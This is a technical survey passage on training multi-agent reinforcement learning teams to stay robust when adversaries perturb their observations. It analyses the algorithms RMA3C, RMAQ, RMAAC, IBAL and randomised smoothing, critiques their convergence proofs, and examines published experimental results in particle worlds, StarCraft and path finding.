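Memory makes good policies harder to find. With a window of four observations, each agent in Game A has $2^{16}=65{,}536$ deterministic policies, so the number of joint policies rises from 16 to about 4.3 billion. Training a neural network avoids listing them all, because the window only makes the network's input four times as long. The network still has to learn which parts of the history matter.

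Memory also makes the worst case harder to compute, because the adversary's decision process must now track what the agents remember. For the same window in Game A, it needs the true state and both agents' last three observations, which makes 128 combinations instead of 2. An LSTM's memory is a list of real numbers, so nobody can enumerate its possible contents. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, as they state it, gives the attacker only the current true state. An attacker that also tracked the LSTM's memory might find more damaging perturbations.

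With a single agent, unlimited memory has a theoretical advantage. Kaplowitz and colleagues argue that an agent can beat any memoryless policy by detecting patterns in what it has been shown, and present what they describe as the first algorithm for approximate equilibria in history-dependent policies. Approximate equilibria exist in finite games by a standard argument. If play stops after a fixed number of steps, an agent and an adversary that remember everything are playing a finite zero-sum game with perfect recall, which always has an equilibrium. Because of discounting, stopping late enough hardly changes the return. But even with only two possible observations, the agent could see any of $2^{1000}$ sequences (about $10^{301}$) in 1,000 steps.

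This argument doesn't extend to a team whose members remember only their own observations and actions. Each member has perfect recall, but the team as a whole does not, because no member knows everything the others have seen and done.

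## Training methods that aim at robust policies

Finding a robust agent policy exactly is NP-hard, and most practical tasks have too many states to list. Researchers instead train neural networks in simulations that include false observations. Some methods train the adversaries together with the agents. Others use a separately built attacker, or penalise a policy whose actions change sharply when the observation changes a little.

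### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Centralised training with decentralised execution uses information during training that the agents won't have once deployed. In a simulator, the training program has access to the true state and every agent's action. A central critic estimates returns from the true state and the joint action, and the program uses these estimates to improve the actors, the networks that choose actions. After training, the designer discards the critic, and each agent keeps its own actor, whose only input is that agent's observation.

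When an agent learns independently, the same action can lead to different results whenever its teammates change their policies. A critic that takes the true state and the joint action as input largely avoids this problem, because the reward and the next state depend only on those two inputs. The critic also never receives false observations. Training therefore requires access to the true state, usually through a simulator.

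### RMA3C

Han and colleagues designed Robust Multi-Agent Adversarial Actor-Critic (RMA3C) to search for a robust agent policy. It has a critic $Q(s,a)$ and, for each agent $i$, an actor $\pi^i$ with weights $\theta^i$ and an adversary network $\chi^i$ with weights $\omega^i$. The paper's main text gives each agent its own critic and the pseudocode has a single one, but they estimate the same quantity because the agents share a reward.

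1. The simulator draws a starting state from $\Pr(s_0)$.
2. Each adversary network reads the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation vector $\Delta^i$. The program adds it to the state and moves the result into a box of radius $d$ around $s$.
3. Each actor reads its perturbed state $\rho^i$ and chooses an action. The program adds random noise to the action so that the team keeps trying new things.
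4. The simulator carries out the joint action and returns the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. The program stores $(s,a,r,s')$ in a replay buffer, which holds up to a million such records.
5. The program updates the critic on 1,024 records drawn at random from the buffer.
6. It updates all the actors and adversaries by gradient descent ascent.
7. It moves a second, slowly changing copy of every network 1% of the way towards the current one. These copies are called target networks.

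The projection in step 2 works on each coordinate $k$ separately:

$$\rho^i_k=s_k+\min\big(d,\max(-d,\Delta^i_k)\big).$$

With $d=1$, the value used in the experiments, a proposed shift of 1.7 becomes 1 and a shift of $-0.4$ is unchanged. The drawback of this hard limit for training is that the gradient is zero for any coordinate whose proposed shift is outside the limit, because small changes to that shift don't affect the observation.

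For the critic update in step 5, Han and colleagues list the inputs but don't print the loss. The inputs imply the standard one, in which primes on networks mark the target copies:

$$L=\text{mean}\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2,\qquad y=r+\gamma\,Q'(s',a'),\qquad a'^i=\pi'^i\big(\chi'^i(s')\big).$$

The next action $a'$ is the one the agents would take after the adversaries perturb $s'$. The critic therefore estimates the return under continued attack and can detect harm that results only from several false observations in a row. The buffer doesn't need to hold the perturbed states, because the reward and the next state depend only on $s$ and $a$.

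Step 6 works on the maximin problem $\max_\pi\min_\chi J(\pi,\chi)$, where $J$ is the expected return averaged over starting states. The agents move up the gradient while the adversaries move down it:

$$\theta^i\leftarrow\theta^i+\eta_\pi\nabla_{\theta^i}J,\qquad \omega^i\leftarrow\omega^i-\eta_\chi\nabla_{\omega^i}J.$$

The critic provides an estimate of these gradients. If the actors and adversaries are deterministic, the chain rule gives, as averages over a set of states,

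$$\nabla_{\theta^i}J\approx\nabla_{\theta^i}\pi^i(\rho^i)\,\nabla_{a^i}Q(s,a),\qquad \nabla_{\omega^i}J\approx\nabla_{\omega^i}\chi^i(s)\,\nabla_{\rho^i}\pi^i(\rho^i)\,\nabla_{a^i}Q(s,a).$$

The adversary's gradient passes through the actor because a false observation matters only if it changes the action.

### Does gradient descent ascent find the maximin?

Han and colleagues take their optimiser from *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2020). Its convergence theory covers problems of the form $\min_x\max_y f(x,y)$ and requires $f$ to be concave in $y$, the inner player's choice. The outer player is supposed to improve its choice against the inner player's best reply, so the inner player takes larger steps to stay close to that reply as the outer player's choice changes.

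In RMA3C, the agents are the outer player and the adversaries are the inner one. The first condition fails because the return is not convex in the weights of the adversary networks. It would usually fail even if the adversaries' policies were stored in tables instead of networks, since an adversary that perturbs one state more often also changes which states the team visits later.

The adversaries should also have the larger step size, but the paper's table of settings lists a learning rate of 0.001 for them and 0.01 for the agents. Its Appendix E.4 gives the two update formulas separate step sizes but no rule for choosing their ratio. Taking 20 optimiser steps at each update doesn't help the adversaries catch up, because the formulas move both sides at every step.

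Simultaneous updates use the same formulas for $\max_\pi\min_\chi J$ and $\min_\chi\max_\pi J$. Only the relative speeds of the two sides' updates determine which side responds to the other. A robust agent policy solves $\max_\pi\min_\chi J$, but when the agents update faster than the adversaries, training is closer to $\min_\chi\max_\pi J$, in which the adversaries commit first.

The three-agent game without a saddle point shows how much this can matter. In its state $s_3$, the adversary decides which action agent 1 plays, and the team earns 1 if all three agents choose the same action. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities that agents 2 and 3 play $a_1$ there, and let $p$ be the probability that the adversary makes agent 1 play $a_1$. The expected reward in $s_3$ is

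$$pxy+(1-p)(1-x)(1-y).$$

The best guarantee, 75, comes from $x=y=0.5$. If $p$ is also 0.5, every gradient is zero, so training could stay at that point. Suppose training instead starts nearby, at $x=y=0.51$ and $p=0.5$, with the learning rates applied directly to the probabilities.

- **Agents 0.01, adversary 0.001.** Agents 2 and 3 are always playing $a_1$ after about 480 steps, when $p$ is still about 0.37. The adversary then lowers $p$ to 0, which takes until about step 850. Now agent 1 always plays $a_2$ in $s_3$, the team earns nothing there, and the value is 66.7. Neither agent 2 nor agent 3 can improve matters alone, so training stays there.
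- **Agents 0.001, adversary 0.01.** Both $x$ and $y$ circle around 0.5 without settling, but the team's guarantee never falls below about 71.

The learning rates of two neural networks are not directly comparable, because one network's gradients may be much larger than the other's. So this example doesn't prove that RMA3C's adversaries learned too slowly. But the published ratio needs a justification, and the theory behind the optimiser supports a ratio in the opposite direction.

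A second gap between the maximin problem and the updates is in how they weight states. The true gradient of $J$ weights each state by how often the team visits it, with later visits discounted. RMA3C's pseudocode doesn't specify which states the optimiser uses in step 6. The usual choice is a random batch from the replay buffer, which ignores the discounting and includes states that older policies visited.

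In an ordinary MDP small enough for a table, such a mismatch is often harmless, since a better action in one state doesn't require a worse one in another. Under attack, the mismatch can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose Game A always starts in $s_2$, the adversaries always show $s_1$, and the agents currently match half the time. Both states are then worth 50. Matching earns 1 more than differing in $s_1$ and 1 less in $s_2$, so the gradient for the matching probability is the share of $s_1$ in the batch minus the share of $s_2$. The correct discounted shares are 49.5% and 50.5%, so the agents should match less, and continuing in that direction leads to the policy worth 100. If 51% of the buffer's records come from $s_1$, the gradient instead makes them match more.

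### Robust multi-agent Q-learning

He et al. instead aim for an equilibrium that holds from every state. Their first algorithm, robust multi-agent Q-learning (RMAQ), stores its estimates in a table. Adversary $i$ picks an action $b^i$, and a known function $f$ turns the true state and $b^i$ into the perturbed state. The entry $q^i(s,a,b)$ estimates agent $i$'s return if, in state $s$, the agents play $a$ and the adversaries play $b$, and all follow the equilibrium afterwards.

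After each step, RMAQ moves one entry for each agent part of the way towards a new estimate:

$$q^i(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,q^i(s,a,b)+\alpha\Big[r^i+\gamma\sum_{a',b'}\chi_*(b'|s')\,\pi_*\big(a'|f(s',b')\big)\,q^i(s',a',b')\Big].$$

Where ordinary Q-learning would use the highest table entry for the next state $s'$, RMAQ uses the expected entry under $(\pi_*,\chi_*)$, an equilibrium of a one-step game at $s'$. In this game, the adversaries choose what to show the agents, the agents act on what they see, and the payoffs are the current table entries. RMAQ has to solve such a game at every update, which He et al. leave to existing solvers. They note that computing an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for ordinary games with a single simultaneous move, meaning no efficient general method is known.

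They prove that the table converges to the equilibrium values with probability 1 under three conditions:

- The program visits every combination of state, agent actions and adversary actions infinitely often.
- The learning rate $\alpha$ shrinks suitably. The printed condition, $\sum\alpha_t^2\le\infty$, excludes nothing. The standard one requires $\sum\alpha_t^2$ to be finite and $\sum\alpha_t$ to be infinite, for each entry. Without the second part, learning could stop too early.
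- The one-step game has an equilibrium at every update. He and colleagues prove this for finite games with a shared reward.

The last condition is weaker than what the algorithm needs. An agent may have to respond differently to the same observation in the games for different true states. Han and colleagues point out that equilibria for separate states therefore can't simply be combined, although they can be in an ordinary Markov game.

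The problem appears in He and colleagues' own test game. Two agents should choose the same action in $s_0$ and different actions in $s_1$, and the state switches only after they earn a reward. The adversaries may show either state. Suppose the table values both states at 100. In the one-step game at $s_0$, both agents can play action 1 whatever they observe and get $1+0.99\times100=100$. At $s_1$, agent 1 can play action 1 and agent 2 action 0 whatever they observe, and they again get 100. The update therefore leaves the values at 100. But to achieve them, agent 2 would have to play action 1 in $s_0$ and action 0 in $s_1$ after the same observations, without knowing which state it is in.

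If the solver instead returns the equilibrium in which both agents flip coins, the values settle at 50, since $0.5+0.99\times50=50$. He and colleagues report values of 49.99 after training, so their solver evidently found equilibria of this kind. But their convergence proof treats all the agents as one player, which gives every one-step game a single value. Under that assumption, the only fixed point in this game is 100, which no memoryless team can achieve against the adversaries, so the theorem and the experiment don't support each other.

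The version of Game A in which a single agent chooses between "match" and "differ" has no equilibrium that holds from both states.

1. If the agent matched more often on one observation than on the other, the adversary would show whichever was worse for the agent in each state. The agent could then gain by swapping its responses. So it must match with the same probability $q$ on both.
2. If the observations still carried information about the true state, the agent could gain from at least one state by using it. So they must carry none.
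3. The agent can then only choose $q$, and a higher $q$ is better from $s_1$ but worse from $s_2$.

RMAQ would still return values here, because the one-step games have equilibria. It would assign 100 to each state, although the worst-case values of any memoryless policy add up to at most 100 across the states. A designer who relied on RMAQ's values would expect twice the average return that the agent can guarantee, and would have no policy that achieves it.

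The table also grows quickly. If all $n$ agents have the same number of actions and all adversaries have the same number of perturbations, it has $n|\mathcal S||\mathcal A^i|^n|\mathcal B^i|^n$ entries, where $\mathcal B^i$ is the set of perturbations available to an adversary. The two-agent test game needs 64 entries. A game with five agents, ten states, four actions per agent and ten perturbations per adversary would need about 5.1 billion.

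### Robust multi-agent actor-critic

He et al.'s second algorithm, robust multi-agent actor-critic (RMAAC), replaces the table with neural networks and the equilibrium solver with gradient steps. Its structure is similar to RMA3C's.

| | RMA3C | RMAAC |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | $Q(s,a)$ for the team | $q^i(s,a,b)$ for each agent |
| Adversary $i$ lowers | the team's return | agent $i$'s return |
| Perturbed state | the state plus a learned shift, kept inside a box | the state plus a learned shift, with or without Gaussian noise |
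| Intended solution | robust agent policy | equilibrium from every state |

For policies that randomise, He and colleagues derive these gradients of agent $i$'s expected return $J^i$:

$$\nabla_{\theta^i}J^i=\mathbb E\big[q^i(s,a,b)\,\nabla_{\theta^i}\log\pi^i(a^i|\rho^i)\big],$$

$$\nabla_{\omega^i}J^i=\mathbb E\big[q^i(s,a,b)\big(\nabla_{\omega^i}\log\chi^i(b^i|s)+g^i\big)\big].$$

Agent $i$ moves up the first gradient, which makes actions with high estimated returns more likely, and its adversary moves down the second. The term $g^i$ is meant to measure how the agent's action probabilities change as the adversary's weights change the perturbed state.

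That term appears to be a mistake. Once the adversary has drawn $b^i$, the perturbed state is fixed, and changing the weights affects only how likely that draw was. The logarithm already accounts for this, so $g^i$ counts the adversary's influence twice.

The published pseudocode uses deterministic policies, for which the calculation is different. The adversary's choice then moves continuously with its weights, and the gradient does have to pass through the agent's action:

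$$\nabla_{\omega^i}J^i\approx\nabla_{\omega^i}\chi^i(s)\big[\nabla_{b^i}q^i+\nabla_{b^i}f\,\nabla_{\rho^i}\pi^i(\rho^i)\,\nabla_{a^i}q^i\big].$$

In a state-adversarial game, the first term in the brackets should be zero, because the perturbation has no effect once the agents' actions are given. The rest has the same form as RMA3C's update. A learned critic may still have a nonzero slope in $b^i$, which would add error to the adversary's training.

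The Gaussian version also departs from the usual model of a limited adversary. He and colleagues set the perturbation limit to 0.5 but add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each coordinate. The noise alone exceeds 0.5 in any given coordinate about 62% of the time, so the agents mostly train on observations perturbed beyond the limit.

With a shared reward, RMAAC and RMA3C both converge to points where no small change to a single network improves that network's objective. This condition is weaker than the solution either method is designed to find. If a game has no equilibrium that holds from every state, the solution RMAAC is designed to find does not exist, although RMAAC may still converge to a policy that works well from the starting states used in training.

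Even a true equilibrium may guarantee less than another policy. In the three-agent game, the outcome worth 66.7 is an equilibrium from every state. Agents 2 and 3 can't gain by changing their actions separately. Agent 1 can't gain either, because playing $a_1$ when it reads $s_2$ would lose in $s_2$ exactly what it gained in $s_3$. An algorithm that found this equilibrium would meet He and colleagues' definition, even though another policy guarantees 75.

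### Training against a separate attacker

A simpler approach is to build an attacker and then train the agents against it. A fixed attacker turns the game into a Dec-POMDP, so any standard method for teams applies. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this reduction for an attacker that changes both the observations and the actions.

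Their attacker doesn't try to minimise the team's reward directly. It splits the agents into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and hides from the first group the parts of its observations that depend most on what the second group does. The measure of dependence is mutual information, written $\mathcal I$: how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each agent $i$ in $G_1$, the attacker sets to zero the $L$ coordinates with the highest scores

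$$\sum_{j\in G_2}\mathcal I\big(o^i_{d,t+1};\,a^j_t\,\big|\,a^i_t,\tau_t\big),$$

where $o^i_{d,t+1}$ is coordinate $d$ of the agent's next observation, $a^j_t$ is the action of agent $j$, and $\tau_t$ is the history. In a StarCraft battle with one agent in the first group and seven in the second, the attacker hides 35 coordinates, and these largely coincide with the ones that show the seven teammates.

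Scoring every possible set of coordinates would take too long, so Lee and colleagues score each coordinate separately and can reuse the scores whenever they regroup the agents. This ignores a correction for overlapping information, which they found to be small. A second attacker changes the agents' actions to weaken the link between the groups. The adversaries in a state-adversarial game can't change actions directly.

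The return against a fixed admissible attacker is only an upper bound on the worst-case expected value, so training can raise that return without raising the worst-case value. Lee and colleagues' method assumes that breaking the link between teammates is close to the most harmful attack. This is plausible in tightly coordinated battles, but an observation can reveal a lot about a teammate's action without mattering for the reward, and a coordinate unrelated to teammates may be the only warning of a trap. Setting a coordinate to zero may also produce an observation outside the admissible set, in which case the bound no longer applies.

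*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) uses gradient attacks instead. Several robots on a grid share one policy network, and each sees only a small window around itself. In a fraction of each training batch, the method replaces the true window with one perturbed by FGSM or PGD. It computes the perturbations on a frozen copy of an ordinary policy trained earlier, not on the network being trained.

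Ahmed first tried attacking the network under training. Within a few iterations, the policy had almost stopped randomising, with its entropy below 0.2 nats compared with a maximum of about 1.6 for five actions. Computing the attack against a frozen earlier policy made training more stable, but it moves the method further from the maximin problem because the new policy's weak points may no longer be those of the old one.

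Ahmed corrects part of this when choosing which version of the network to keep. The program attacks the current network with FGSM and PGD at two strengths at regular intervals, then keeps the version with the highest average success at the end. This requires only some extra evaluation. However, the average over four attacks can be high even if the network fails against one of them, so keeping the version with the best minimum would be closer to a worst-case criterion.

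### Penalties for sharp changes in the policy

Another approach is to train the policy to respond similarly to similar observations, which leaves an adversary less to exploit. ERNIE (Bukharin and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, and Lee and colleagues list it among the methods that add a regularisation term, a penalty in the training loss. Ahmed uses two such penalties.

The first comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 work on single agents. For each observation $o$ that the agents encounter, it looks for the admissible change $\delta$ that alters the action probabilities most:

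$$R_{\text{worst}}(\theta)=\mathbb E_o\Big[\max_{\delta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|o+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The bar on $\bar\theta$ means that the program holds the first distribution fixed while computing the gradient. Finding the best $\delta$ takes several gradient steps per batch, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass through the network.

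The second penalty replaces the search with one random change $\delta$, drawn uniformly from a small box, so it needs only one extra forward pass. But it measures the policy's average sensitivity, and a policy that is steady under almost all random changes can still fail in a few directions.

The full training loss adds both to the usual loss of PPO, the underlying learning algorithm:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}+\beta R_{\text{random}}+\kappa R_{\text{worst}},$$

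where $\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}$ includes the usual terms for estimating values and encouraging exploration. Ahmed keeps $\kappa$ at zero for the first part of training and then raises it gradually. Otherwise the agents would face a penalty for reacting to their observations before they had learned to use them.

Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss from an attack links the penalty to worst-case value. By a standard inequality, a divergence of $D$ means that the action probabilities change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is useful only if the divergence stays below about 0.00005 in every state, but the penalty is an average over the states the agents visit. In a team, the agents' changes add up, so each agent's change has to be smaller still. In practice, the penalty is a reasonable training aid but does not guarantee worst-case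 value.

A smoother policy can also have a lower guarantee. In the three-agent game, the penalty in $s_3$ is zero only if agent 1 acts the same way on every observation, and that restriction lowers the team's best guarantee from 75 to 66.7.

### Randomised smoothing and certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the agent's action. Randomised smoothing produces one without analysing the inside of the network. The program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the observation many times, records which action the network prefers each time, and takes the most frequent one. If that action has probability $p_A>1/2$ under the noise, it remains the most frequent for any change of the observation with length less than

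$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.1$, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.13 and a probability of 0.999 gives 0.31.

Ahmed trains with this radius using a method called MACER, which adds a penalty when the estimated radius falls below a target. This is the final stage, after the adversarial training, and it uses observations that the current policy encounters. Ahmed chose MACER partly because it needs little computation, whereas a related method that also searches for adversarial perturbations of the noisy observations would have roughly doubled the training time. Applying the same penalty afterwards, while training a copy to imitate the finished policy, ruined performance even without an attack.

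The certificate covers only the smoothed policy, which would have to run the network many times at each step. The robots that Ahmed tests run the network once per step, so the certificate does not apply to them. Ahmed acknowledges this and uses the certificate's radius only to check how smooth the policy is.

The second limit is that the radius bounds the perturbation's Euclidean length, while the adversary may shift every coordinate by up to $\epsilon$. In $k$ dimensions, such a shift can be as long as $\epsilon\sqrt k$. Ahmed's robots see three layers of a 5-by-5 window, or 75 numbers, so a limit of 0.2 per coordinate allows a length of about 1.73. Certifying an action against all such shifts with $p_A=0.999$ would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.56. Because the window's entries are 0 or 1, this noise would hide much of what the robot needs to see.

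Finally, certifying one action does not bound the return. If every agent's action were certified in every state the team could reach, the smoothed team would lose nothing under attack, but a single uncertified action can lead the team into unchecked states. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the program estimates $p_A$ by sampling. Four agents acting over 25 steps require 100 certificates, and if each has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as about 10%.

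## What the experiments show

Researchers have tested teams defended against state perturbations in simulated navigation, combat, robot control and path finding. A team's score under a particular attack is at best an upper bound on its worst-case value, so one team can look more robust than another because it faced a weaker attack.

### RMA3C in four particle worlds

Han and colleagues tested RMA3C, which trains agents and adversaries together, in four tasks where small discs move on a plane.

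- **Cooperative navigation:** three agents spread out over three landmarks and lose reward when they collide.
- **Exchange target:** two agents each have a target that only the other one knows, so they have to communicate.
- **Keep-away:** one agent tries to reach a landmark while an opponent tries to push it away.
- **Physical deception:** two agents know which of two landmarks is the target and try to hide this from an opponent.

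The experiments compare the proposed method with three others that were not designed for false observations. MADDPG is an actor-critic method with centralized critics, and M3DDPG is a version of it that guards against partners that act badly. MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO, was tested only on the two cooperative tasks.

The adversaries and the random noise could shift each coordinate by up to 1. In the standard versions of these tasks, starting positions lie between −1 and 1, so a shift of this size can move an object halfway across the field. The learned adversary is a saved copy of the adversary networks from RMA3C's training. The table gives average rewards from ten runs and 2,000 test episodes, and higher rewards are better.

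| Task | Best baseline, no perturbation | Best baseline, random noise | RMA3C, random noise | Best baseline, learned adversary | RMA3C, learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | $-381.70$ | $-478.96$ | $-390.20$ | $-515.85$ | $-400.82$ |
| Exchange target | $-37.62$ | $-54.40$ | $-46.23$ | $-70.68$ | $-50.23$ |
| Keep-away | $-8.54$ | $-11.21$ | $-9.02$ | $-13.51$ | $-9.64$ |
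| Physical deception | 3.03 | 1.30 | 2.48 | $-0.70$ | 1.23 |

RMA3C has the best average in all four tasks, under both random noise and the learned adversary. The paper's headline gains of 46.56% under random noise and 54.02% under the learned adversary are over MAPPO in exchange target, where MAPPO was the weakest baseline. The gains over M3DDPG, the strongest baseline in that task, are much smaller, at 15.0% and 28.9%. In cooperative navigation, the gains over the best baseline are 18.5% and 22.3%.

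Percentages are a poor measure here because they depend on the zero point of the reward scale. In physical deception under noise, RMA3C improves on the best baseline by 91%, from 1.30 to 2.48. Adding 100 to every episode's reward would reduce that figure to about 1%, although the absolute difference would be the same.

The certainty of the smaller gains is also hard to judge, because the paper does not specify whether the published spread of each score is between the ten runs or between single episodes. In exchange target under noise, RMA3C leads M3DDPG by about 8, and each score has a spread of about 25. The lead is smaller than its standard error if that spread is between runs, but about ten standard errors if it is between episodes.

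With six agents in cooperative navigation, RMA3C's lead almost disappeared. Under the learned adversary, RMA3C scored $-3079$ and MAPPO $-3122$, a difference of 1.4%. MAPPO was the best baseline with six agents, although it had been the worst with three.

Han and colleagues don't report RMA3C's score without perturbations, so we can't tell directly how much its robust training lowers performance in that setting. The loss is probably small in cooperative navigation, since RMA3C under noise did nearly as well as the best baseline did with true observations. In exchange target, it scored about 9 lower than that baseline, and we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the noise and how much from the training.

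### An adversary from the same training run

RMA3C's agents had already adapted to the learned adversary during training, so their scores against it may overstate how well they do in the worst case. To estimate that, we would freeze the agents, train several new attackers against them and keep the lowest score. The learned adversary may be much weaker than these attackers, because its networks were trained at a tenth of the agents' learning rate. The paper also gives two different training lengths, 100,000 episodes in the main text and 10,000 in the table of settings.

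The baselines faced an adversary trained to exploit another team's policy. An adversary trained against each baseline would probably lower that baseline's score too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the published one.

Han and colleagues describe training the baselines against the same saved adversary used to test them. This gave the baselines one advantage, because a fixed adversary is much easier to play against than one that keeps adapting, and they could learn its behaviour during training. They still scored lower, which is some evidence for training the agents and the adversary together.

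A team that ignores its observations would have been another useful baseline. In Game A, no policy has a better guarantee than the best policy that ignores observations. In the particle worlds, observations that can be shifted by up to 1 may also carry little reliable information. If agents without observations scored about $-400$ in cooperative navigation, RMA3C might have learned little more than to ignore observations. That could be the right policy, but the sensors might then not be worth buying.

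Han and colleagues also retrained RMA3C with different limits on the perturbation, and rewards fell as the limit rose, as we would expect.

The theory assumes a shared reward, so it doesn't cover keep-away and physical deception, and Han and colleagues offer those scores only as empirical support. A high score against an opponent can also mean that the opponent played badly. The existence theorem covers finite games, but all four tasks have continuous states. This second mismatch matters less for the experiments, because trained networks can be compared whether or not an exact optimum exists.

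He and colleagues report that their similar algorithm, RMAAC, also beat several ordinary and robust methods in a number of benchmark tasks with perturbed states. In cooperative navigation, its memoryless version scored $-210.41$, compared with $-400.82$ for RMA3C. The higher score doesn't show that RMAAC is better, because the two tests used different adversaries and RMAAC's perturbation limit was 0.5 instead of 1.

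### Does robustness carry over?

A designer rarely knows which disturbance a team will face, so it matters whether training against one kind helps with others. Li and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on this, from 82,620 experiments covering 18 tasks, 34 training configurations, 27 test conditions and five random seeds. The tasks come from four environments: robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and voltage control in power grids.

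Li and colleagues trained all the policies in the main comparison without disturbances, using MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO, an algorithm related to MAPPO for teams of dissimilar agents. They then tested each policy under 13 disturbances: six to observations, six to actions and one to the physics of the environment. They define robustness as the average return during a disturbance, and resilience as the return after the disturbance has stopped, starting from the state it left. In a state-adversarial game the disturbance never stops, so only robustness is relevant here.

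The policies that cooperated best in ordinary conditions also held up best under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Performance in ordinary conditions is therefore a reasonable guide to robustness only when the disturbance does little harm.

Li and colleagues conclude that robustness does not generalise between observations, actions and physics, or between attacks on one agent and attacks on all. Their statistical tests support only the weaker claim that the correlation between two disturbances is lower when they belong to different groups, and it can still be well above zero.

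The sample sizes in those tests also match the number of ordered pairs of disturbances, which suggests that the tests counted each correlation twice. After correcting for this, the difference among observations, actions and physics would probably still be significant, but the difference between one agent and all agents might not be, since it was significant only at the 5% level.

Robustness seems to depend on the algorithm, but the ranking differs between studies. Li and colleagues found that MAPPO and HAPPO were more robust than MADDPG to disturbed observations. In Han and colleagues' particle worlds, MAPPO lost more performance than MADDPG in both cooperative tasks. RMA3C's main gains are therefore measured against a baseline whose weakness may be specific to those tasks or settings.

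Ordinary tuning can also make a large difference. Using the best settings for each task raised robustness by an average of 34.78%. This figure is probably too high, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same measures they then reported. Their result for ERNIE, a defence that penalises sharp changes in the policy, is less affected by this problem because they used settings chosen for undefended policies. ERNIE's robustness rose by 65.83%, and its score without disturbances rose by 89.43%. If a study tunes its own method more carefully than its baselines, the tuning could account for much of the apparent gain from the defence.

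Lee and colleagues compared defences in six StarCraft battles. They added each defence to QMIX, a standard method that learns a joint value for the team. Each policy trained for 10 million steps, with five random seeds per method.

FGSM training exposes the agents to gradient-based false observations, and ATLA exposes them to learned ones. WALL trains them against Wolfpack, an attack that changes one agent's actions and then those of selected teammates. IBAL, which Lee and colleagues propose, hides groups of teammates from each other and changes some actions. The table shows their published win rates as percentages, averaged over the six battles.

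| Defence | No attack | FGSM | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 74 | 40 | 6 |
| FGSM training | 97 | 97 | 61 | 9 |
| ATLA | 97 | 91 | 63 | 11 |
| ERNIE | 97 | 85 | 55 | 7 |
| WALL | 98 | 89 | 92 | 14 |
| IBAL | 99 | 93 | 86 | 86 |

Robustness to one attack partly carries over to others. Training against the FGSM attack almost cancels its effect. It also raises the win rate against Wolfpack from 40% to 61%, although Wolfpack doesn't alter the observations. It hardly helps against the interaction-breaking attack.

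We can learn little about falsified observations from that last attack because it also replaces actions. In the tests on the three smallest battles, it replaces the attacked agent's action at every step. An undefended team of three marines never wins under this attack, and it never wins with one marine disabled. In these battles the attack is close to removing a teammate, which no adversary in a state-adversarial game can do.

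IBAL's training did help when a teammate was actually missing. In a battle of two stalkers and three zealots against the same force, with one teammate disabled, IBAL won 81.7% of the time and the next best defence won 8.3%.

The ranking of the defences depends heavily on which attacks the test includes. Lee and colleagues test policies under six conditions: no attack, random disturbances, FGSM, Wolfpack, another attack on actions, and the interaction-breaking attack. IBAL's lowest win rate across these conditions is between 62% and 91%, depending on the battle, while no other method's lowest rate exceeds 39% in any battle.

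Excluding IBAL's own attack, WALL has the higher minimum in four of the six battles. If we also exclude Wolfpack, so that neither method faces the attack it trained on, IBAL has the higher minimum in five, by 14 points in the battle of three marines and by about 3 points or less in the other four.

An average can hide a complete failure. In the battle of three marines, WALL averages 64% over the six conditions but never wins under the interaction-breaking attack.

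The tests also omit learned attacks on observations, which did the most damage to most of the single agents in Zhang and colleagues' work. Lee and colleagues used such an attack to train the ATLA agents but not to test any agents. Their only gradient-based attack on observations, FGSM, perturbs one randomly chosen agent's observation per step, by up to 0.1 in each coordinate. The win rates under FGSM are probably well above the worst case even for perturbations this small.

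### What robustness costs without an attack

Without adversarial perturbations, the defended StarCraft teams did about as well as the undefended one. The undefended team already won 97% of its battles, so the defenses had little room to improve on it, but a substantial drop in performance would have been visible.

Lee and colleagues also ran three harder battles with random line-ups and starting positions. Without an attack, the undefended team won 54% of the time on average, compared with 53% for the team trained with FGSM, 56% with ATLA and 69% with IBAL. Again, there is no sign that training against attacks hurts performance when there is no attack, and IBAL's training apparently helped the agents handle ordinary variation between battles.

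This is consistent with Game A, where coin-flipping hurts performance because the adversary can make two states that need opposite responses look identical. A perturbation of 0.1 seldom does this in a StarCraft battle. When the agents can still work out what to do, training mainly has to correct the network's sensitivity to small changes, and performance without perturbations need not drop.

Defences that alter the observations before the agent sees them can harm performance more than the attacks do. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark of defences, includes two that clip or screen unusual observations. Both did badly in its lunar landing task. In its highway driving task, attacks had little effect on an undefended agent, but the agent's performance dropped substantially when these defences were switched on, because they distorted its observations.

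### Path finding and the limits of an attack suite

Ahmed's path-finding study comes closer than the others to a worst-case criterion, because it reports the lowest score over 21 attack settings as well as the average. Ten of the settings are gradient attacks (FGSM and PGD at five strengths each), and the other eleven are forms of sensor noise. Four robots have 64 steps to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid, and success is the percentage that arrive.

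| Training | No attack | Average over 21 settings | Lowest of 21 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 95.8 | 73.3 | 2.5 |
| Adversarial training | 96.7 | 92.4 | 59.2 |
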